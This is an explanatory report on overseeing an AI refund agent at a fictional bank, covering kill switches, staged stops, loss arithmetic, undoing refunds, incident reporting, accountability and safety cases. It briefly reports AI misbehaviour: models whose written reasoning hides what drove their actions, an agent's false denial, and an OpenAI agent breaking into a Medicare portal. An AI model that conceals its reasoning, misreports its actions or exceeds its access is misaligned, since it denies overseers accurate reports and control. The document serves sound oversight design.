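Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can save an investigator hours. When the agent refunded a charge because the sub-agent had read 4 May as 5 April, the agent's written reasoning would probably have included a cancellation date of 5 April. An investigator could have compared that date with the email and found the fault within minutes.

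But the model's written reasoning may not reflect what led to the refund. The confident tone of a complaint, for example, can influence a model's decision without appearing in its reasoning. A model can also write a neat justification for a choice it would have made anyway. Training can make this worse, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out the parts that would reveal bad behavior. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

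Investigators should therefore treat the agent's written reasoning as a lead to test. If the agent wrote that it paid because the customer had cancelled in time, staff can rerun the case in the simulation with a cancellation date after the deadline. If the agent still pays in most of ten runs, the date probably didn't decide the case. An agent's later answers to questions are no more trustworthy, as the false denial at OpenAI shows.

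### The parts of a stop control

A stop control, often called a kill switch, is a tested means of halting an agent and withdrawing its permissions. It may look like one button, but the bank has to do five things:

1. **Detect the problem.** Software or a person notices unusual totals, refused calls or complaints.
2. **Decide to stop.** Someone on duty, or a fixed rule, makes the decision.
3. **Block new actions.** The gateway refuses every call that would change something.
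4. **Revoke credentials.** The authorisation server cancels the tokens of the agent and its sub-agents and issues no more.
5. **Deal with half-finished work.** Staff find each case in which the agent had started making changes, and complete or reverse them.

Blocking comes before revoking because a token the agent already holds may keep working for up to ten minutes. Revoking is still necessary in case the agent has found a way around the gateway.

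Interrupted cases are easy to forget, so software should give clerks a list of them with the last confirmed step in each. Suppose the agent is stopped after refunding $60 but before writing the case note. The clerk who takes over sees an open case with no sign of a payment and may try to pay again. The ledger would block a second refund, but the customer still wouldn't have heard from the bank.

A supplier's stop mechanism is a poor substitute for the customer's own. OpenAI's monitoring can halt a conversation, but it reviews actions after the fact, so a payment may already have gone through, and halting the conversation doesn't reverse it. Some kinds of request only produce an alert, and requests through one of OpenAI's interfaces aren't covered at all. An alert marked as paused confirms only that OpenAI registered a block, not that the agent stopped. OpenAI tells customers to stop sending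 further actions themselves and not to retry the work automatically.

A sudden full stop can also do harm. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, the consultant Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, warns that taking AI offline in the middle of payments without a fallback is an operational incident in its own right. Meghji recommends stopping in stages, which for the dispute agent could be:

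| Stage | What the agent may still do | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Pay refunds up to a lower hourly cap | Totals look odd, but nobody has found an error |
| Constrain | Settle only familiar kinds of dispute | One kind of case is going wrong |
| Require approval | Prepare refunds for people to approve | Errors in the daily sample are rising |
| Full stop | Nothing | The agent has paid a wrong card, or staff suspect an attack |

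The bank could use the approval stage only briefly. Its five reviewers together can examine 300 cases a day, so most of the 2,000 refunds would have to wait.

### How much the bank loses before a stop

Suppose an airline has collapsed and left thousands of disputes open. A faulty update makes the agent accept every claim, and it pays one $200 refund a second. Staff take 45 minutes to notice and another 15 to stop it. Without a cap, the bank loses

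*rate of loss* × (*time to notice* + *time to stop*) = $200 × 3,600 seconds = $720,000.

The 45 minutes before anyone noticed account for $540,000 of this. With the gateway's rolling cap, the agent can't pay more than $10,000 in unapproved refunds in that hour, however slowly staff respond. If nobody notices for longer, it can pay up to another $10,000 each hour until it reaches a daily cap.

If the bank had no cap, an automatic alert would help most. The bank already requires staff to suspend the agent if it pays out more than $30,000 in an hour, and the fault would reach that amount within 150 seconds. An alert at that point would reduce the loss to about $210,000 if stopping the agent then took 15 minutes. If software stopped the agent within ten seconds of the alert, the bank would lose about $32,000.

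With the cap in place, however, that alert would never go off, because the fault couldn't push unapproved payments close to $30,000. The bank also has to watch the refunds that the gateway holds. In this example, at least 3,550 of them would join the reviewers' queue within an hour, compared with about eight in a normal hour.

Slow faults can cost as much as fast ones. Meghji calls a system that makes slightly wrong decisions for months "the quiet disaster". If the dispute agent overpaid each of its 1,800 small daily refunds by $5, the bank would lose $9,000 a day, or $720,000 in 80 days, without the agent exceeding the cap. The bank's daily sample should reveal this fault almost at once if reviewers check the amount as well as the claim.

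### Undoing completed steps

Staff can't simply rewind a settled dispute, because the refund, the note and the message are in different systems and the customer may already have acted on them. They need compensating transactions, which are new actions that offset completed ones. The bank should choose one for each action before it grants the permission:

| Completed action | Compensating transaction | What may remain |
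|---|---|---|
| Refund in the ledger, not yet sent | Cancel it | Nothing, if staff act in time |
| Refund sent to the customer in error | Charge the card again, after telling the customer | The customer may dispute it or be unable to pay |
| Refund sent to a wrong card | Ask the recipient's bank to return it | The money may be gone |
| Wrong case note | Add a correction and keep the original | Someone may have relied on the note |
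| Wrong message | Send a correction | The bank may have to keep its promise |

Each compensating entry should refer to the original entry so that, if the software sends the compensating entry twice, the ledger rejects the duplicate and the customer doesn't pay twice. Staff or fixed software should make these entries, not the agent that caused the problem.

Some actions cannot be undone. A hospital can cancel a prescription renewal before the pharmacy fills it, but once the patient has taken the drug, the hospital can only warn the patient, run tests and treat any harm. Using a stop control after a wrong renewal only prevents later ones, so the hospital has to rely on approval and fixed limits to prevent the first.

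### Who may stop the agent and who may restart it

Any reviewer, on-call engineer or member of the security team should be able to stop the dispute agent at any hour without asking a manager. An unnecessary one-hour stop delays only about 83 refunds, so the bank shouldn't penalise staff for false alarms. Software may also stop the agent when it crosses a fixed limit.

Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it, and software should never do it alone. The head of card disputes could decide together with someone who had no part in building the agent. In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board similarly suggests that staff who didn't design or develop a system should monitor it after deployment. Before restarting the agent, the two decision-makers should know what caused the problem, repeat the tests that the repair calls for and check that clerks have dealt with the interrupted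 cases. The bank can then start again at the pilot's scale, with 5% of small refunds and a limit of $500 an hour.

### Doing the work by hand

While the agent is off, people have to settle the disputes it would have handled. If a clerk needs 12 minutes to settle a dispute from scratch, 2,000 disputes take 400 hours, or 67 clerks working six productive hours each. A bank that introduced an agent to save that work is unlikely to keep that many clerks in reserve.

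With 20 trained clerks on duty, the bank could settle 600 disputes a day, and stopping the agent for five days would leave a backlog of 7,000. The bank has to decide in advance which cases to handle first. US rules generally give a bank ten business days to investigate a debit card error, unless it credits the customer provisionally, so those cases are more urgent than most credit card disputes. A hospital would start with patients about to run out of medication.

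The clerks must also still know how to do the work, and people can lose skills that they stop using. Drills show whether they do. The bank could stop the agent on an ordinary Tuesday, at a time that only the organiser knows, and measure:

- how many minutes pass between the order to stop and the agent's last change to any system;
- how many interrupted cases the clerks find, compared with the number in the records;
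- whether the clerks' own logins and permissions still work;
- how many disputes they settle in an hour, and how many they get wrong.

Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America executive, told American Banker that a kill switch "you haven't tested in production isn't a control." A hospital should be more careful and have extra staff ready before it switches off an agent that handles prescriptions.

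Drills should also include attacks. The Financial Stability Board describes a library of scenarios kept by the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a forum of UK firms and authorities. In one 2026 scenario in the library, an attacker uses AI agents to get past a firm's internal controls, create staff accounts and commit fraud through them. This would be a hard test for the fictional bank, because an attacker with the right two staff accounts could restart an agent the bank had just stopped.

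### Reporting an incident

Most reporting duties predate agents and depend on what happened, whatever caused it:

| Rule | What the organisation must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US bank incident rule | Computer incidents that materially disrupt the bank, to its federal supervisor | 36 hours after the bank determines that one has occurred |
| DORA, for EU financial firms | Major technology incidents, to the supervisor | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
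| EU data protection law | Breaches of personal data that may put people at risk, to the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| HIPAA, for US health care | Breaches of unsecured patient information, to the patients | Without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days after discovery |
| US device rules, for hospitals | Deaths that a device may have contributed to, to the FDA and the maker | 10 working days |
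| EU device rules, for makers | Serious incidents, to the national authority | 15 days, or 10 for a death |

Under DORA, firms must send an update within 72 hours of the first notice and a final report about a month later. US hospitals must report breaches of patient information to the health department as well as to the patients. If a breach affects 500 or more people, they must notify both at the same time.

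Some agent failures fall outside all of these duties. If the dispute agent pays $10,000 in unjustified refunds while every system works normally, the bank probably has nothing to report under the US incident rule. If the agent sends one customer's transaction records to another customer, privacy rules may apply even though no money moved. A prescription agent that contributes to a death comes under the device rules only if it counts as a device. The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms also share incidents and near misses with one another through dedicated industry centres.

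A deadline that starts when an organisation becomes aware of an incident does not speed up detection. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

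The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

OpenAI could have found the breach from its records, but it took up to 54 days to find it and then at least 29 more to tell the agency. The fictional bank can shorten both delays by having software check the agent's records every day and by listing in advance whom to call at its supervisors, merchants and partner banks. It also needs to watch its inbox for security reports, since an outsider's agent may one day break into the bank.

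### How prepared banks are

For its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US banking professionals in April which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. About 38% chose reporting failures to regulators, 34% chose kill-switch protocols, and the rest chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks. American Banker's headline suggests that 72% of banks have neither kill switches nor a way to report AI failures, but the 72% combines the respondents who chose either area.

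Since everybody had to choose a weakest area, the answers don't show whether any bank lacks a stop control. Someone whose bank tests its kill switch every month could still have chosen kill switches, and someone whose bank has none could have chosen reporting. The survey also counted people, not banks. Wolters Kluwer (2026) had already misread the result before the headline appeared. In its press release of 28 May, it described the 34% as respondents "saying model kill-switch protocols aren't in place", but the survey hadn't asked whether they were.

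## Owners, suppliers and the decision to deploy

Somebody has to decide how many wrong refunds are acceptable, whether to take a supplier's new model and whether the dispute agent may launch at all. The fictional bank divides the work like this:

| Role | Who | What they decide or check |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Head of card disputes | What the agent is for and how many errors the bank will accept |
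| Technical owner | Engineer in charge of the agent's software | Whether the agent, gateway and logs work as designed |
| Independent risk staff | A team outside refunds and engineering | Whether the evidence supports the owners' claims |
| Internal audit | Auditors who report to the board | Whether the owners and risk staff did their jobs |
| Board | Directors | How much risk the bank takes, and what it needs to hear about |

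Financial firms call this arrangement the three lines model. The first line runs the business and owns its risks, so it includes the engineer as well as the head of card disputes. Risk and compliance staff form the second line, which sets rules and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third. The model fails when people do another line's work. If risk staff write the gateway's rules because the engineers are busy, they will later be checking their own work.

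The OCC's framework has similar roles. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may name accountable executives and use-case owners and require approval at "meaningful lifecycle gates". Internal reports may cover incidents, exceptions to controls, compensation to customers and dependence on particular suppliers. A report that reviewers caught 35 of 50 planted errors is more useful to directors than an "amber" rating for AI risk, which gives them little to act on.

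In an English hospital, the clinical safety officer writes the safety case and also approves it, and so does some of the work of both the first and second lines. A clinician is well placed to see how a wrong renewal could hurt a patient, but someone who has spent three months writing the case is a poor judge of it. The hospital could ask a clinician from outside the project to review the case before the officer approves it.

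### Agents that fall between teams

Suppose the supplier updates the dispute agent's model in May. The supplier team finds the contract unchanged, the security team finds the same permissions, and the data team finds the same data. The model risk team follows the US guidance, which leaves out language models. Each team has done its job, but nobody has repeated the tests on the updated model.

Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, which comments on the Financial Stability Board's draft, calls this "taxonomy-gap risk", where each team sees one component and no team is accountable for the authority of the whole system. The company proposes that firms assess a "delegated decision-and-action system", made up of the models and their instructions, memory, tools, permissions and data, as well as the points where people decide. Like the OCC, it stresses what a system has authority to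 do.

That makes it harder to avoid controls by calling an agent a "copilot" or a "workflow tool". But it is hard to decide where the system ends. The dispute agent depends on the card system, which depends on dozens of others, and a unit that included them all would cover the whole bank. A workable boundary includes everything the agent's owners can change and lists shared systems as dependencies. Certavixx Technologies offers no evidence that firms organised this way have fewer failures, but a single owner for the whole agent would at least have had a reason to ask about tests in May.

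### Personal accountability in the United Kingdom

Under the UK's Senior Managers regime, which has covered banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of the business areas they answer for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can take action against the manager personally, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the conduct rules also require senior managers to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively.

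No senior manager has a prescribed responsibility for AI, as Addleshaw Goddard also points out, so each firm has to decide who answers for an agent. For the dispute agent, that could be the executive in charge of retail banking, operations or technology. If the statements of responsibility are vague about this, each executive may assume that another is responsible.

The Mills Review, a report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, leaves the regime unchanged, but A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how it applies to autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*). According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the review recognises that the regime will come under growing pressure as AI starts to act for firms and consumers. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported that in November the FCA reminded firms that their obligations for agentic AI remain with the business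 and its senior managers.

#### Blame without control

A named manager may take the blame for an agent they had no practical way to control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported calls for the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failings. The lawyer David Rundle argues that the FCA's October examples of good and poor practice do little to clarify what it expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

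In *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?*, the consultants Finn, Stringer and Nakvi reply that the regime has never required senior managers to do everything personally. A manager who answers for 500 clerks doesn't read every letter they send. This reply is fair only if the manager can control the agent about as well as he or she can control the clerks, and a supplier can change an agent overnight, far faster than anyone could change how 500 people work.

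Regulators may punish an executive for not making sure a supplier is properly supervised. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform run by a sister company, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised the sister company adequately, including by getting enough assurance that the company was ready. The PRA did not expect him to run the platform himself.

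To give the head of card disputes real control, the bank would need to provide:

- the power to stop the agent, refuse a new model and delay a launch without a superior's consent;
- a budget for reviewers and for clerks who can take over;
- weekly figures on sampled errors, held refunds and complaints, sent by someone who doesn't work for the agent's developers;
- notice of every change to the model, its permissions and the systems it depends on.

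If the head of card disputes asks for a sixth reviewer and the finance director refuses, the bank should record the request and the refusal so that anyone who later investigates can see who made the decision.

### What a bank can learn about a bought model

In Sound Practice 12 of its June draft, the Financial Stability Board asks firms to investigate outside suppliers before buying from them and to secure contract terms on monitoring, information, audit, data, continuity and termination. A bank can usually get a model card, in which the developer describes a model's uses, limits and known biases, but these cards are generally not written for finance. The developer may explain in the card how it built the model but not how to connect it safely to a refund ledger.

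A supplier may also hold a certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an outside audit of how the supplier manages AI, but the certificate doesn't show whether the model reads the date 04/05 as April or May. The supplier can't always answer a bank's questions either. In one of the board's examples, the vendor of a model that helps an insurer process claims admits that it doesn't fully understand how the model produces its outputs.

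Audit rights let the bank's auditors check who at the supplier can see customers' data and whether engineers follow the supplier's procedure for releasing changes. Auditors can't find a model's mistakes by inspecting its billions of parameters, so the bank's own tests remain the best evidence of how the model handles its disputes. Small banks may lack the bargaining power or staff for an audit, and the board mentions pooled audits, in which several firms share one.

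#### When information is missing

The board accepts that firms will sometimes fail to get enough information, and suggests "compensating controls" while calling them sub-optimal:

| Substitute control | How the fictional bank could use it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More testing before launch | Add European emails and rare types of merchant | Cases nobody thought of |
| Low-risk uses first | Let the agent draft refunds for six months | How it behaves when it pays |
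| Closer human oversight for a time | Lower the approval threshold from $200 to $100 | Errors that reviewers also miss |
| Warranties and indemnities | Make the supplier pay for losses from undisclosed changes | Harm to customers, and losses above the supplier's cap |

If none of these brings the risk within the bank's limits, the board says it may decide not to use the model.

#### Changes, exit and concentration

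Some large international banks in a case study by the board have contracts that require suppliers to notify them of changes. The banks also read suppliers' release notes to find AI features they haven't approved. Reading the notes matters because a supplier can add an agent to software that a bank bought years ago for something else.

The notice period should be long enough to complete the tests. Shadow running takes the fictional bank 15 days. If the earlier stages take another 10, the bank needs at least 25 days' notice of a new model. It also needs the right to keep the old model if the new one fails.

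Changing suppliers requires the same tests, which makes a sudden exit expensive. If the supplier stopped service without warning, the bank's clerks would fall behind by 1,400 disputes a day, leaving 35,000 waiting after 25 days. The bank could avoid most of this backlog by testing a second model in advance and repeating those tests when either model changes. For high-risk uses, the board's draft recommends exit strategies that include another provider or a manual service, and suggests that firms ensure they can take their data with them.

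A second supplier is little help if its product runs on the same underlying model, so the bank has to ask what each product is built on. Concentration also puts the wider financial system at risk, because one faulty update could disrupt many banks at once. UK authorities can directly oversee suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical, but the Treasury had designated none when Addleshaw Goddard reviewed the rules. A single bank can't solve this problem, but it can list its dependencies, and the board suggests joint exercises with suppliers.

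### A safety case for the dispute agent

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain has long required one for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, and the NHS requires one for health software. Unlike a file of test results, a safety case links each result to the claim it is meant to support, so a critic can challenge the reasoning as well as the data.

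Suppose the dispute agent has passed the simulation, the attacks and shadow running. The bank's main claim could be that the agent, with its current model and permissions, is safe enough to pay refunds of up to $200 by itself and larger ones with approval. Four claims support it:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can pay only the card charged, and never more than the disputed amount | Testers couldn't get any other payment past the ledger | A route to the payment system that nobody has mapped |
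| A fault can't pay out more than $10,000 of unapproved refunds in an hour | The gateway held the excess, even when refunds arrived together | Small overpayments that stay under the cap for months |
| Serious errors are rare | None in 30,000 shadow cases, so probably fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Similar disputes come in groups, so the limit may be nearer 1 in 3,400 |
| People can catch errors and take over | Reviewers caught 35 of 50 planted errors, and clerks completed a stop drill | Reviewers caught only 6 of 15 forged emails |

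The four claims are most vulnerable to a forged email, which can defeat all of them at once. The refund it triggers goes to the right card for the right amount and stays well below the hourly cap. Shadow running compares the agent with clerks, who may believe the same forgery, and reviewers miss most forgeries. Another 30,000 shadow cases would add evidence to the file without reducing this risk.

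The bank therefore decides to confirm cancellations with the merchant before paying any refund above $200. The 200 checks a day take three minutes each, or ten hours in total, which requires about two more reviewers. The bank accepts the risk on smaller refunds because the trigger for repeat claims stops one customer from taking more than $200 in 30 days without review.

#### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson recommended that they try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

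The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

An agent that has handled 30,000 cases without a serious error could encourage the same assumption. The bank can ask a risk analyst who had no part in the project to write the case that the agent is unsafe, with access to the same evidence and a week to look for more. The analyst would probably start with the forged emails. The bias will remain if the analyst's manager also wants the launch, so the analyst's case should go to the release meeting unedited.

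### The release meeting

At the fictional bank, the head of card disputes proposes the launch. The technical owner, the head of independent risk and the head of security can each refuse it. Only the board's risk committee can overrule a refusal, and it must give its reasons in writing. Internal audit attends without a vote because it may later have to audit the decision.

Some findings should mean no deployment, however good the other results are. Certavixx Technologies criticises the Financial Stability Board's menu of practices because firms may treat strength in one as making up for weakness in another. It names four failings that nothing else can offset:

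- unrestricted access to customers' funds;
- no limit on the tools the agent can use;
- no audit trail that is safe from alteration;
- an emergency stop that nobody has tested.

The reasoning is the same as for letting the worst factor set the risk tier. A hospital could add an irreversible action, such as changing a dose, that no person or fixed limit checks beforehand.

The bank approves the dispute agent with conditions. The agent starts with the pilot's 90 small refunds a day and a cap of $500 an hour. It can't issue refunds above $200 until the merchant checks are working, and the supplier must keep the model version fixed. Each condition has an owner and a date. The gateway enforces the cap and the $200 limit, so staff don't have to remember to apply them.

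The approval expires after 12 months, or earlier if something important changes. Certavixx Technologies would instead review agents only after events such as a new model, new permissions, a different group of customers or an incident at a shared supplier. It argues that calendar reviews are too slow for a model that changes overnight and wasteful for an agent that hasn't changed. The bank keeps the yearly expiry to catch small changes that add up. A change can also raise a licensing question. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the FCA has noted that some agentic products may evolve in ways that bring them within regulation.

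#### Do such reviews change outcomes?

No study seems to have compared AI agents that went through a release review with similar agents that didn't. The nearest good evidence comes from surgery, where teams go through a safety checklist before they operate. After eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients (Haynes et al., 2009). When Ontario made checklists compulsory, deaths at 101 hospitals fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance (Urbach et al., 2014). One possible explanation for the smaller drop is that some teams ticked the boxes without discussing the items.

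TSB also held a release meeting before its 2018 platform move. Its board approved the move after managers reported that the platform was ready, although testers had load-tested only one of the platform's two data centres, according to a later investigation by the law firm Slaughter and May. A release file should therefore list any untested parts alongside the test results.

Few public accounts describe a review that stopped an AI system. The Financial Stability Board describes a bank that postponed a trading model. But Certavixx Technologies complains that no case study shows a breached threshold, an override or a kill switch in use, and asks for at least one case about a failure.

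A bank can track how many proposals the meeting refuses, delays or changes. If 40 out of 40 pass unchanged, the meeting may be a formality, or teams may be fixing problems in their proposals before submitting them. Internal audit could test which is true by submitting a proposal with a serious flaw, such as a stop drill that never took place, and seeing whether anyone asks for the drill record.
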